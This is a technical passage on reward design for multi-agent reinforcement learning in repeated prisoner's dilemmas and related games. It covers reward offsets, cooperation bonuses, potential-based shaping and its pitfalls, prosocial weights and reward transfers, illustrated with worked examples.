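Their remedy, which comes from Naik and colleagues, is reward centering. The learner keeps a running estimate r̄ of its average reward and subtracts it from each reward r. In the simplest case, after moving from state s to state s', it computes the prediction error

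δ = r - r̄ + γV(s') - V(s),

where V is its estimate of a state's value. It then raises V(s) by αδ and r̄ by ηαδ, where α is the learning rate and η is a positive constant. A single number now absorbs most of the offset, so the learner no longer has to rediscover it in every state. Wan and colleagues report that centering removed the harm from the offset completely. It also helped with unaltered rewards, by 9% on average for PPO and 158% for SAC, although a single swimming task accounts for nearly all of SAC's figure.

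These were single-agent tasks, so the evidence applies only partly to games. When several agents learn at once, each agent's average reward shifts as the others change, and the estimate of that average has to track the shifts. Centering is also itself an offset, equal to minus the average reward, so it changes the value of leaving a game that agents can leave. Wan and colleagues write that offsets make sense only in continuing tasks because they change the problem in episodic ones. That is right if the agent can affect an episode's length, but too strict for a game that always lasts ten rounds.

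The ten-round game has a smaller version of the same difficulty. An offset of 100 per round adds 1,000 to the return from round one but only 100 to the return from round ten. An agent that sees the round number can learn this decline, but to one that doesn't, it looks like random variation of several hundred in its returns, when a single move changes the immediate reward by 2. A common precaution is to rescale the returns in each training batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Altmann and colleagues show that this cancels any offset or positive rescaling that applies to all the rewards in the batch.

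### Offsets that change which equilibrium the agents reach

Learners often begin with value estimates close to 0, and adding a constant to every reward changes whether those estimates are too high or too low. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant b is equivalent to lowering the initial estimates by b/(1 - γ). A negative b therefore makes the initial estimates optimistic, which encourages the agent to explore, while a positive b has the opposite effect. In a grid maze whose only reward was at the far corner, a negative b helped a Q-learner more than an established method that rewards agents for visiting rarely seen states.

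Suppose two Q-learners in the running game start with all their estimates at 0 and happen to defect first. With c = +1, the estimate for defecting rises above 0, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will then cooperate only when it explores at random. With c = -1, the estimate for defecting falls below 0, and the learner tries cooperating the next time it is in the same situation. The offset changes how the learners behave even though it leaves the equilibria unchanged. Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners needed optimistic initial estimates to escape from defection. A large enough positive offset would have made those same estimates no longer optimistic. Anyone comparing two experiments on the same game should therefore check whether they used the same offset.

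### A bonus for every cooperative move

A bonus, unlike an offset, changes the payoff differences between moves. The table shows one player's payoff in a single round of the running example under four arrangements, along with the equilibria in which neither player randomises.

| Added to the round | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect | Equilibria of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
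| Nothing | 2 | -2 | 4 | 0 | Both defect |
| Offset of 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | Both defect |
| Bonus of 3 for each cooperative move | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Both cooperate |
| Bonus of 3 for mutual cooperation | 5 | -2 | 4 | 0 | Both cooperate, or both defect |

Suppose a player receives a bonus b each time it cooperates. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 2 + b and defecting yields 4. Against a defector, cooperating yields -2 + b and defecting yields 0. When b is greater than 2, cooperating is the better move whatever the other player does, which makes it a dominant strategy for the round.

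In other prisoner's dilemmas, the bonus has to exceed both T - R (greed) and P - S (fear). With Garrido-Merchán's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, greed is 2 and fear is 1. A bonus of 1.5 would exceed fear but not greed. Each player would then do better by cooperating with a defector and defecting against a cooperator, so in the pure-strategy equilibria, one player exploits the other.

With b = 3 in every round of the running game, the same backward induction gives the opposite result. Both players cooperate in round ten whatever has happened, so their choices in round nine can't affect round ten. They therefore cooperate in round nine too, and so on back to round one. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is to cooperate after every history.

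This strategy ignores the other player's actions, just as constant defection does. The designer has replaced one trivial equilibrium with another, and an observer still learns nothing about reciprocity. The new strategy is also easy to exploit. Under the original payoffs, a player trained this way loses 20 over ten rounds against a constant defector, who gains 40.

A bonus below 2 leaves defection dominant in each round, so it changes nothing in the ten-round game. In the open-ended game, though, a bonus of b = 1 lowers the minimum continuation probability at which permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation from 0.5 to 0.25. But Baker's selfish agents defected even well above the threshold, so lowering it may not help.

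The required bonus depends on the scale of the payoffs. Adding a constant to every payoff leaves the required bonus at 2, but multiplying every payoff by ten raises it to 20. Altmann and colleagues examine what happens when designers overlook this. In MATE, one scheme they test, agents reward each other with tokens of fixed size x. Mutual cooperators gain 2x each, a lone cooperator gains x, and the defector who exploits it loses x. Cooperation is at least as good as defection when x is at least P - S and at least (T - R)/3, so the running game requires a token of at least 2. When they changed the reward scale during training, cooperation under MATE declined in nearly every game they tried.

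Their own scheme, DRIVE, sets the transfers from the differences between the agents' rewards. In a prisoner's dilemma it swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and a lone cooperator, so in the running example the defector would receive -2 and the cooperator 4. This works at any payoff scale if the agents report their rewards truthfully. But it also makes cooperation dominant, so the objection about unconditional cooperation applies here too.

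### The same bonus in the last round only

Giving the bonus only in round ten, where cooperation starts to unravel, doesn't prevent defection in the first nine rounds. With a bonus of 3 for each cooperative move in round ten, both players cooperate in that round and earn 5 each, whatever they did earlier. That adds the same 5 to every cell of round nine's payoff table, so by backward induction the players still defect in rounds nine to one, whatever the history. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

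A player could try to prevent this by threatening to defect in round ten if the other defects earlier. The threat is large enough to deter early defection, because it would cut the other player's last-round payoff from 5 to 1. But carrying it out would lower the punisher's own payoff by 1, since cooperation is now dominant in round ten. Cooperation that relies on this threat is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one.

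Smith (1995) uses the same reasoning in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* to prove a more general version of the theorem that Yang and Rinard state. Making the last round more rewarding doesn't help if it has only one equilibrium.

### A last-round bonus for mutual cooperation

The result changes if both players must cooperate in round ten to receive the bonus. With a bonus of 3, mutual cooperation gives each player 5, and a player who defects instead gets 4, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the round. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who cooperates alone gets no bonus and ends up with -2. In a third equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability two thirds. The players can now reward or punish earlier play by choosing between mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 5, and mutual defection, which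 gives them 0.

Suppose both players use permanent retaliation, defecting in all the remaining rounds once either has defected. If neither does, each earns 2 in each of the first nine rounds and 5 in the last, a total of 23. Deviating never pays:

- A player who defects in round ten earns 18 + 4 = 22.
- A player who first defects in round nine earns 16 + 4 = 20, because it gains 2 in that round and loses 5 in the next.
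- A player who first defects earlier earns less still, down to 4 for defecting in round one.

The punishment is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of every round, including the altered one. The pair of strategies is therefore subgame-perfect, and it sustains cooperation from round one even though the designer changed only one cell of the payoff table in one round. The smallest bonus that works is again just above 2, since the payoff for mutual cooperation must exceed 4 in round ten.

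This is an instance of a well-known result in economics. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a version of the folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibria of long games of known length. The key condition is that each player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. The unaltered running game does not meet this condition.

Their theorem assumes the same stage game in every round, but here the last round differs. Their later paper, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996), fits this case better. It treats a repeated game as a finite stretch of play followed by an "end-game" of any kind. The end-game can serve as a threat if its equilibria have payoffs that are far enough apart. If the stage game has an inefficient equilibrium, the threat only has to exceed the gain from deviating from some outcome that both players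 prefer to that equilibrium. In the running game, that gain is 2 and the threat is 5.

With enough rounds, the altered game therefore has the same variety of equilibria as the open-ended game, along with its problem of equilibrium selection.

With more than two agents, the designer may not need to give every agent two equilibrium payoffs directly. Smith describes a three-player game in which only one player starts with two. The threat of the worse payoff persuades that player to choose moves it would otherwise avoid. Those moves give a second player something to lose, and threatening both players does the same for the third. But the third player has more than one possible equilibrium payoff only if the game lasts at least 19 rounds.

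### Why learners may still defect

Constant defection remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium under the last-round bonus, because a player whose partner always defects never receives the bonus and does best by defecting too. The bonus makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee that learners will find it.

If the other player cooperates with probability p in round ten, cooperating earns (4 + b)p - 2 on average and defecting earns 4p, so cooperating is better when p is greater than 2/b. With a bonus of 3, the other player has to cooperate more than two thirds of the time, but untrained agents that move at random cooperate only half the time. They would therefore start by learning to defect even in the round with the bonus. For cooperation to be the better reply to a random partner, the bonus has to exceed 4, which is twice the minimum needed to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

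A large bonus also carries the risk that agents quickly learn to cooperate in round ten regardless of what happened before. The threat of defection in round ten then disappears, and they have no reason to cooperate in rounds one to nine. For the bonus to work as intended, the agents have to learn to withhold cooperation in round ten from a partner who defected earlier, but random early play gives them little reason to learn this. A designer can check whether they have learned it by forcing one agent to defect in round nine and watching what the other does in round ten.

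*Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) raises a related objection, that such equilibria may not survive if the players can renegotiate. After a defection in round nine, both players would get 0 in the last round if they carry out the punishment and 5 if they skip it. Players who could talk would be tempted to skip it, and knowing this, they would have less to fear from defecting. Learning agents without a communication channel cannot make such an agreement, but they could still learn to skip the punishment if both happen to cooperate after a defection often enough.

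### A conditional bonus in an energy market

The designer can also add a bonus for joint cooperation throughout the game. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies software agents that schedule household appliances when electricity costs more at times of high demand. In its simplified game, two households want the same time slot. If both use it, each bears a congestion cost of 1. If one moves, it bears a cost of 1 + p for the inconvenience, with p between 0 and 1, and the other bears no cost. If both move, each bears 2 + p. In a single round, both keep to their preferred slot. If the game repeats forever, they can do better by taking turns, which is an equilibrium when p is below the discount factor. At p = 0.5, taking turns cuts the average cost from 1 to 0.75.

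An agent cannot see the other household's choices, only total demand and the price, so its bonus depends on indirect signs that both sides have cooperated. The agent receives the bonus only if it accepted a higher cost than its best response would have given it, its own cost is below its recent average, and the cost to the population is also below average. An agent that gives way to a partner who never reciprocates should not meet these conditions.

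Perera and colleagues simulated two large populations in which better-performing strategies spread. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies, with p = 0.5. Without the bonus, most runs with a discount factor of 0.51 ended with both sides insisting on the preferred slot, while more runs ended in turn-taking when the discount factor was 0.95. With the bonus, the populations converged on turn-taking at both discount factors. Policy-gradient learners in a fuller simulation of the market also began to take turns.

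They emphasise that the bonus does not change the game's pure equilibria (those in which no player randomises) and only affects which one the populations reach. This is true at the two discount factors just mentioned. But they also report that the bonus produces cooperation at very low discount factors. By their condition, turn-taking is not an equilibrium of the original game when the discount factor is below 0.5, so below that value the bonus must be creating an equilibrium as well as helping populations find one.

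The bonus is also very large. In the simplified game, it reduces an agent's cost by 100(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.51 the reduction is 49, while the game's costs range from 0 to 2.5. In the basic version of the fuller simulation, the training signal weighted the bonus at 0.99 and the agent's actual cost at 0.01 whenever the conditions for the bonus held. It is unsurprising that agents learned to take turns under such a strong incentive, and the results don't show how small the bonus could be and still work.

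In the study, when only one side uses the bonus, both sides pay less than they would if neither used it, so adopting it does not leave a household worse off. At low discount factors, however, the side without the bonus benefits more, because agents trained with the bonus are more likely to give way first.

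## Shaping rewards that leave the equilibria unchanged

A bonus can create or destroy equilibria because it raises the total that some strategies earn and not others. Potential-based shaping is a way of adding rewards during play that come to the same total whatever the agents do. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. Each time play moves from a state s to a state s', the agent receives an extra reward of

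F(s, s') = γΦ(s') - Φ(s),

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. The agent gains reward on entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed the method in 1999, when ad hoc bonuses already had a poor record. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for heading towards its goal and learned to ride in circles.

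### How the terms cancel

Suppose γ = 1 in the running game, and the potential is 3 after a round of mutual cooperation and 0 otherwise, including at the start. The first time both players cooperate, each receives 2 + 3 = 5. If both cooperate again, each receives 2 + 3 - 3 = 2. If only one of them defects instead, the defector receives 4 - 3 = 1.

Defecting is still better by 2, as in the original game, even though its immediate reward is now 1 and that of cooperating is 2. The player who cooperated is still in a state with a potential of 3, which shaping will subtract from their rewards later. The defector's reward already includes this subtraction. Cooperating is therefore worth -1 in total, and defecting is worth 1.

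Over an episode of N steps that passes through states s₀, s₁, ..., s_N, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γ^N Φ(s_N) - Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between cancels, because it is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted, with the same discount, when the agent leaves. If the final potential is 0, the total is -Φ(s₀), which no agent's moves can affect. In a game that never ends, the first term goes to 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

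A constant offset in a game of fixed length is a special case of potential-based shaping. With γ = 1, an offset of c per round is equivalent to a potential of -c times the number of rounds left, which rises by c each round and reaches 0 at the end. The formula also gives the earlier correction for agents that can leave early. With c = -1, an agent that leaves before round four moves from a potential of 7 to an end state with a potential of 0, so it receives the same -7.

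### The theorem for a single agent

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that an optimal policy for the shaped task is also optimal for the original task, and the other way round. Klassen sets out the proof, which rests on the Bellman equation. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s', a')],

where r is the immediate reward, the maximum is over the next action a', and E is the average over what might happen next. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s') to the reward and subtract it from the future value. The result is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q(s, a) - Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best.

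The same shift applies to the value of every policy, so a policy that falls slightly short of the optimum in the shaped task falls short by the same amount in the original task. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

The proof holds even for a poor potential, but the choice of potential affects how fast the agent learns. The ideal potential is the state's true optimal value. Every state's shaped value is then 0, and the agent can tell good actions from bad ones from the immediate shaped reward. A designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a grid in which each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The number of steps remaining was roughly estimated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential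 was the negative of that estimate.

### The theorem for games

With several learners there is no single optimal policy to preserve, so the corresponding claim is about Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) prove it from the cancelling sum in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. When the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping lowers the remaining agent's return by Φ(s₀) under every policy, so the ranking of its policies doesn't change. A set of policies is an equilibrium if no agent can increase its return by changing only its own policy. Shaping therefore neither adds nor removes equilibria, however many agents receive it.

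*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) reaches the same result using the Bellman equation. It treats each state as a payoff table whose entries include the value of future play, and shows that shaping subtracts the same number from every entry in a player's table. Each player can have a different potential, and the potential of any end state must be 0.

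Their argument applies from every state onward, so it also covers subgame-perfect equilibria, as long as the state records any history the strategies depend on. The potential can also depend on the round number. The course notes *Reward Shaping* prove this for a single agent in tasks of fixed length, with a separate potential for each time step.

Therefore, no potential, however large, can make cooperation an equilibrium outcome of the running game. If agents with shaped rewards can see the round number and still end up cooperating for ten rounds, then either training has not finished, the learners cannot find their best responses, or the shaping contains a mistake.

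### What "necessary" means

Lu and colleagues also prove that the potential-based form is necessary. For any shaping reward that lacks this form, some game exists in which it changes the equilibrium, though they do not prove that it does so in every game.

Their proof constructs such a game with three states. In the first state, player 1 can go directly to the third state or take a detour through the second, and the other players' moves have no effect. If the shaping reward does not come from a potential, its total can differ between the two routes, say by Δ > 0 in favor of the detour. The original game is given a reward of Δ/2 for the direct route and none for the detour, so player 1 should go directly. Adding the shaping reward makes the detour better by Δ/2.

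The designer's own game may be very different from this one. In the ten-round running example, a bonus of 1 for each cooperative move does not come from a potential, because players who always cooperate collect more of it than players who always defect. The bonus still leaves constant defection as the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) makes a similar point about single-agent tasks. If the designer knows how likely each action is to lead to each state, other shaping rewards can also be harmless, such as any whose expected value is the same for every action in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. However, a designer can rely on potential-based shaping without knowing how the environment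 works.

### Changing which equilibrium the agents reach

Shaping can still alter the outcome when a game has several equilibria, because it changes what the agents try early in training. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with a fixed potential makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). Devlin and Kudenko extend the proof to several learners. The shaped and unshaped learners also make the same choices if those choices depend only on how an agent's estimates compare with one another, as they do under the usual exploration rules.

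Shaping is therefore closely related to the optimistic initial estimates that let Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners escape defection. A potential raises the estimates of all actions in a state equally, so it does not favour any of them directly. It influences the choice between them through the next update, when actions that lead to a state with a high potential look better than the others.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks a or b, and they earn 10 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, as is taking the risky branch with both agents picking a or both picking b. Mismatching on the risky branch is not an equilibrium because the first agent would do better on the safe branch.

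Pairs of Q-learners trained for 100,000 episodes with γ = 1, and each condition was repeated 100 times. The helpful potential was 5 at the start, 10 on the risky branch and 15 after a match. The misleading potential assigned the 15 to a mismatch instead. A fourth group received plain bonuses for entering states, which were not subtracted on leaving: 5 for the start, 10 for the risky branch and 30 for a mismatch.

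| Added reward | Where the agents ended up |
|---|---|
| None | Matching 72% of the time |
| Helpful potential | Matching 100% of the time |
| Misleading potential | The safe branch; matching 0% of the time |
| Plain bonuses | Mismatching |

With the plain bonuses, mismatching earns 10 + 30 - 10 = 30 after the start, while matching earns 20 and the safe branch 9, so mismatching becomes an equilibrium. The misleading potential also encouraged mismatching but could not make it last. However, it kept the agents from reaching the better equilibrium, presumably because they mismatched so often on the risky branch that the first agent learned to avoid that branch. They settled on the safe branch after about 10,000 episodes, while the unshaped agents took about 29,000 to settle, so faster convergence is not evidence of a good potential.

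The result also limits what a designer can conclude from the theorem about the original game. Both potentials left the game's equilibria unchanged, but agents coordinated perfectly with one and never with the other. A designer who sees shaped agents coordinate therefore learns much more about the potential than about how often agents would coordinate without shaping.

### Social reward shaping in the prisoner's dilemma

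Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a potential to steer learners towards cooperation. Their game had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a discount factor of 0.9 and no known last round, and the agents saw only the previous round. They found the same three subgame-perfect strategies that Usui and Ueda later did, and chose win-stay, lose-shift, which has by far the highest average reward of the three when players sometimes move at random.

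The potential comes from the values of the states when both players use win-stay, lose-shift. Without random moves, if the players made the same move in the last round, both cooperate from then on, which is worth 3/(1 - 0.9) = 30. If their moves differed, both defect once and then cooperate, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28.

Suppose both players cooperated in the last round and the partner is about to cooperate again. With this potential, cooperating gives a shaped reward of 3 + 0.9 × 30 - 30 = 0, and defecting gives 4 + 0.9 × 28 - 30 = -0.8. Defecting now brings an immediate loss, so an agent can learn that it was a mistake without waiting for its partner's response.

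In the experiments, Babes and colleagues added the potential to the agent's initial estimates, as Wiewiora's result allows. They ran 1,000 games of 40,000 rounds each against an ordinary Q-learner and averaged the agent's payoff over the last 5,000 rounds.

| Agent facing an ordinary Q-learner | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learner | 1.51 | 2.78 | 2.92 |
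| Q-learner with shaping | 2.25 | 2.79 | 2.81 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 |

Shaping greatly improved the bad runs but hardly changed the typical one. Tit-for-tat did even better against this opponent, but it cannot exploit a partner who always cooperates. The shaped learner exploited such a partner as well as the ordinary learner did (both averaged about 3.97 a round). As the theorem predicts, the potential did not commit the agent to cooperation.

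Babes and colleagues note that the gain disappears if the opponent learns too slowly, because the shaped agent then adapts to the opponent before the opponent has adapted to it. It is also unclear how much the details of the potential contributed. The ordinary learners began with all their estimates at 0, far below the true values, while the shaped one began at 28 or 30. The study did not test a uniform starting value of 30, which would have been nearly the same but required no knowledge of win-stay, lose-shift. Optimistic starting values alone may therefore explain much of the improvement.

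The recipe also does not carry over directly to an open-ended version of the running game, where win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium at any discount factor. Babes and colleagues report the same obstacle when the temptation payoff in their game rises from 4 to 5. A mutually beneficial subgame-perfect equilibrium then exists only if the agents can remember two rounds.

### Forgetting to set the final potential to zero

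The most common way to break the guarantee is to overlook the final state. In the ten-round game, a designer might write a potential function that returns 3 whenever both players cooperated in the previous round. If they both cooperate in round ten, it also returns 3 in the final state. The agents never leave that state, so the shaping reward never subtracts the 3.

With γ = 1 and a starting potential of 0, the leftover term is Φ(s₁₀), which equals 3 if both players cooperate in round ten and 0 otherwise. This is the same as a last-round bonus of 3 for mutual cooperation, which makes cooperation from round one a subgame-perfect outcome. The table gives one player's total for several ways of playing the game.

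| Play over ten rounds | Original game | Final potential left at 3 or 0 | Final potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate throughout | 20 | 23 | 20 |
| Both cooperate for nine rounds, then this player defects alone | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Both cooperate for eight rounds, this player defects alone in round nine, and both defect in round ten | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both defect throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |

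In the correct version, players who cooperated in round nine each lose 3 in round ten whatever they do, so defecting is still better by 2. In the faulty version, defecting is worse by 1. The faulty version is a different game, so a designer who trusted the theorem would wrongly conclude that self-interested agents had learned to cooperate in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

The problem remains with discounting. At γ = 0.9, the unpaid amount is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 in round ten, still more than the 2 that a player gains by defecting. In general, the error creates a cooperative equilibrium when the potential exceeds 2/γ. Below that level, the error does not change the equilibrium outcome, so it can go unnoticed until someone increases the potential.

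Grześ derived the leftover term for episodic tasks in general and showed that it can add an equilibrium to Devlin and Kudenko's coordination game. He stops the game after two moves, so it ends on the match, the mismatch or the safe payoff, and gives the mismatch a large potential that no later step subtracts. Mismatching then earns that potential minus 10, which beats matching when the potential exceeds 20. Devlin and Kudenko's misleading potential was only 15, so their experiment would have looked correct even with this error.

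He had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move, but this only shifts the error back by one step. In the running game, the agents would then keep the 3 from round nine. They would still defect in round ten, but mutual cooperation in rounds one to nine would become a subgame-perfect outcome, giving each agent 18 + 3 = 21.

The remedy is to set the potential to 0 whenever an episode ends, even if the same state has a different potential mid-episode. When γ = 1, any other constant also works if it is the same for every ending. With discounting and episodes of varying length, a shared nonzero constant can still affect the agent's choices, because the agent can change the constant's present value by ending the episode sooner or later.

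Some training software cuts off an endless game for convenience and adds the learner's estimate of the rewards that would have followed. The designer should then keep the potential at the cutoff, because that estimate already includes the later shaping rewards that cancel the potential. For all other episodes, the designer can log the shaping rewards and check that their discounted sum is the same for every episode with the same starting state.

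Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, deliberately leave the final potentials in place. In a task whose only reward is at a distant goal, correct shaping gives the same return to every episode that misses the goal, however close the agent came. The leftover term gives near misses a different return from episodes that end far from the goal, so the agent explores in a more useful direction.

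One way to recover the optimal policy for the original reward is to train two learners on the same experience. The first receives the shaped reward and chooses the actions, and the second receives the original reward and supplies the final policy. In a single-agent task, the second learner provably converges to the optimum. The proof would not carry over directly to a game, because the partners would adapt to the first learner's behaviour. The second learner would then learn a good response to partners it had never played with.

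### Using the wrong discount factor

The potentials cancel only if the γ in the shaping formula is the one the learner uses. Suppose the designer adds Φ(s') - Φ(s) to the reward, as if γ were 1, but the learner uses γ = 0.95. An agent that reaches a state with a potential of 3 gains 3 now and loses 3 in the next round, which the learner discounts to 2.85, so the agent keeps 0.15 each time. In general, every visit to a nonterminal state leaves a bonus of (1 - γ)Φ(s), where γ is the learner's discount factor.

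In the ten-round game, a bonus of 0.15 for mutual cooperation is far too small to matter. It would have to exceed 2, which at γ = 0.95 requires a potential above 40. Potentials that large are plausible, since designers are advised to base them on the value of a state, and values grow as γ approaches 1. Endless mutual cooperation in the running game is worth 2/(1 - γ), or 40 at γ = 0.95. If the designer uses that value as the potential after mutual cooperation and 0 elsewhere, the mismatch leaves a bonus of exactly 2 at any discount factor, which is enough to cancel the temptation to defect.

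In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained up to eight agents to move items between the machines of a simulated factory. Most of their experiments had a mismatch of this kind, with γ = 1 in the shaping and 0.95 in the learners. They acknowledge that the guarantee requires equal values but judge the practical effect negligible in their case, citing another experiment in which both values were 1 and the end state had a potential of 0. That experiment also introduced emergency signals, so it does not isolate the effect of the discount factor. The agents were rewarded only through differences in potential, so there was no original reward whose optimal policy the theorem could preserve. The study therefore gives little reason to expect a mismatch to be harmless in a game where cooperation and defection are closely balanced.

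### Potentials that change during training

Designers sometimes update the potential while the agents learn, for example by basing it on a running estimate of each state's value. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that the equilibria survive if the agent pays back exactly what it received. The shaping reward becomes

γΦ(s', t') - Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t' the time at which it arrived in s'. The program therefore has to store the old potential. If the potential after mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 4 while the agents are in that state, and the program looks up the new figure when they leave, they receive 3 and pay back 4. The missing 1 is an unintended penalty for having cooperated.

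When the potential changes during learning, shaping is no longer equivalent to choosing different initial value estimates, because those are set before the changes occur. But the potential never has to converge. In a single-agent maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, Devlin and Kudenko drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a square. The agent still learned the shortest route, though more slowly than without shaping.

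They also repeated the coordination game with random potentials, lowering the safe payoff to 5 and using a discount factor of 0.99. The shaped agents never settled on mismatching, even when the potentials were always at least 35 for mismatches and at most 15 for the other states. Shaped agents reached the matching outcome more often than unshaped agents, which reached it less than 10% of the time.

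Agents without shaping had matched 72% of the time in the 2011 experiment, even though the safe branch was worth more then, which should have made matching harder. The later runs lasted 500 episodes instead of 100,000, with a high learning rate and exploration that faded quickly. Random potentials carry no information about the game, so they probably helped by making the agents try more combinations of moves. A designer who sees shaping improve coordination should therefore also try training for longer, or with more exploration, before crediting the choice of potential.

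## Rewards that count what other agents receive

No potential can make cooperation an equilibrium outcome of the running game, so a designer who wants cooperation must change the payoffs themselves. A bonus does this by rewarding particular moves. Other designs make each agent's training reward depend on what the other agents receive, and the agents have to discover which moves increase it. The simplest of these designs change every agent's reward in the same way.

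### Prosocial weights

An agent with a prosocial weight of w trains on (1 - w) times its own reward plus w times the other agent's. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, and at w = 0.5 it counts both rewards equally.

In the running game, cooperating instead of defecting always costs an agent 2 and gives the other agent 4. It therefore changes the agent's training reward by

-2(1 - w) + 4w = 6w - 2,

which is positive when w is greater than 1/3. This is true whatever the other agent does, so cooperation is dominant above 1/3 and defection is dominant below it. At exactly 1/3 the agent is indifferent.

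The switch is this abrupt because greed and fear are equally strong in the running game. With Garrido-Merchán's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is the better reply to a defector once the weight exceeds 0.2, but the better reply to a cooperator only once it exceeds 0.4. At a weight of 0.3, one agent exploits the other in the pure equilibria. A designer who raises the weight gradually may therefore pass through a stage that looks worse than mutual defection.

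In the ten-round game, a weight above 1/3 makes cooperating after every history the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, as does a bonus of more than 2 for every cooperative move. A weight below 1/3 leaves the equilibrium unchanged. In the open-ended game, a weight of 0.2 lowers the temptation payoff from 4 to 2.8, so permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the continuation probability is at least about 0.29, rather than 0.5.

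### How much sharing a game needs

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) measures how far a game's incentives are from the common good. It adds k times the sum of all players' payoffs to each player's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest k at which some outcome that maximizes the sum is a Nash equilibrium.

In the running game, total welfare is 4 when both players cooperate and 2 when one defects. Each player receives 2 + 4k if both cooperate, and a player who defects while the other cooperates receives 4 + 2k. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when k is at least 1, so the selfishness level is 1.

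This is the same threshold as w = 1/3. Adding k times the total gives an agent's own payoff a weight of 1 + k and the other's a weight of k. Dividing both weights by their sum, 1 + 2k, gives the other's payoff a weight of k/(1 + 2k), which is 1/3 at k = 1. Apt and Schäfer's version makes all the payoffs three times as large at k = 1, but this doesn't affect the equilibria.

The level can also be read as a lone defector's gain divided by the resulting loss in total welfare, which here is 2/2 = 1. Adding a constant to every payoff or multiplying every payoff by a positive number leaves this ratio unchanged. A designer who multiplies the payoffs by ten can therefore keep the same prosocial weight, but would have to multiply a bonus by ten too.

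A larger group may need more or less sharing to sustain cooperation, depending on how the benefits of cooperating spread. For an n-player prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs c and gives b to each of the others, Apt and Schäfer find a level of c/(b(n - 1) - c). With the running game's cost of 2 and benefit of 4, the level falls from 1 with two players to 1/7 with five, because each cooperator helps more players at the same cost. In a public goods game that doubles the money players contribute and splits it evenly, the level rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.8 with ten, because each contributor gets back a smaller part of what it gave.

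Sharing rewards cannot help in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss. The two rewards always sum to 0, so adding the total to each agent's reward changes nothing. With a prosocial weight of w on the other agent's reward and 1 - w on its own, each agent's reward is multiplied by 1 - 2w. This shrinks the training signal as w rises towards 0.5 and removes it at 0.5.

### Transfers and gifts

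Agents can also transfer part of their rewards to one another. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du et al., 2023) considers players who sign a binding contract before the game to keep a share s of their rewards and divide the rest among the other players. It looks for the largest s at which cooperation becomes dominant. With two players, the contract gives the same payoffs as a prosocial weight of 1 - s, so in the running game each player can keep at most two thirds of its rewards. The contract must transfer the same share when the game lasts a known number of rounds, because backward induction reduces each round to a single-round game.

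Willis and colleagues set a stricter requirement than Apt and Schäfer, because they require cooperation to be a dominant strategy and not just an equilibrium, which may depend on everyone expecting it. Any stag hunt in which joint hunting gives the highest total has a selfishness level of 0, because joint hunting is already an equilibrium. But in the stag hunt that Willis and colleagues use, players must give up a third of their rewards before hunting is a dominant strategy.

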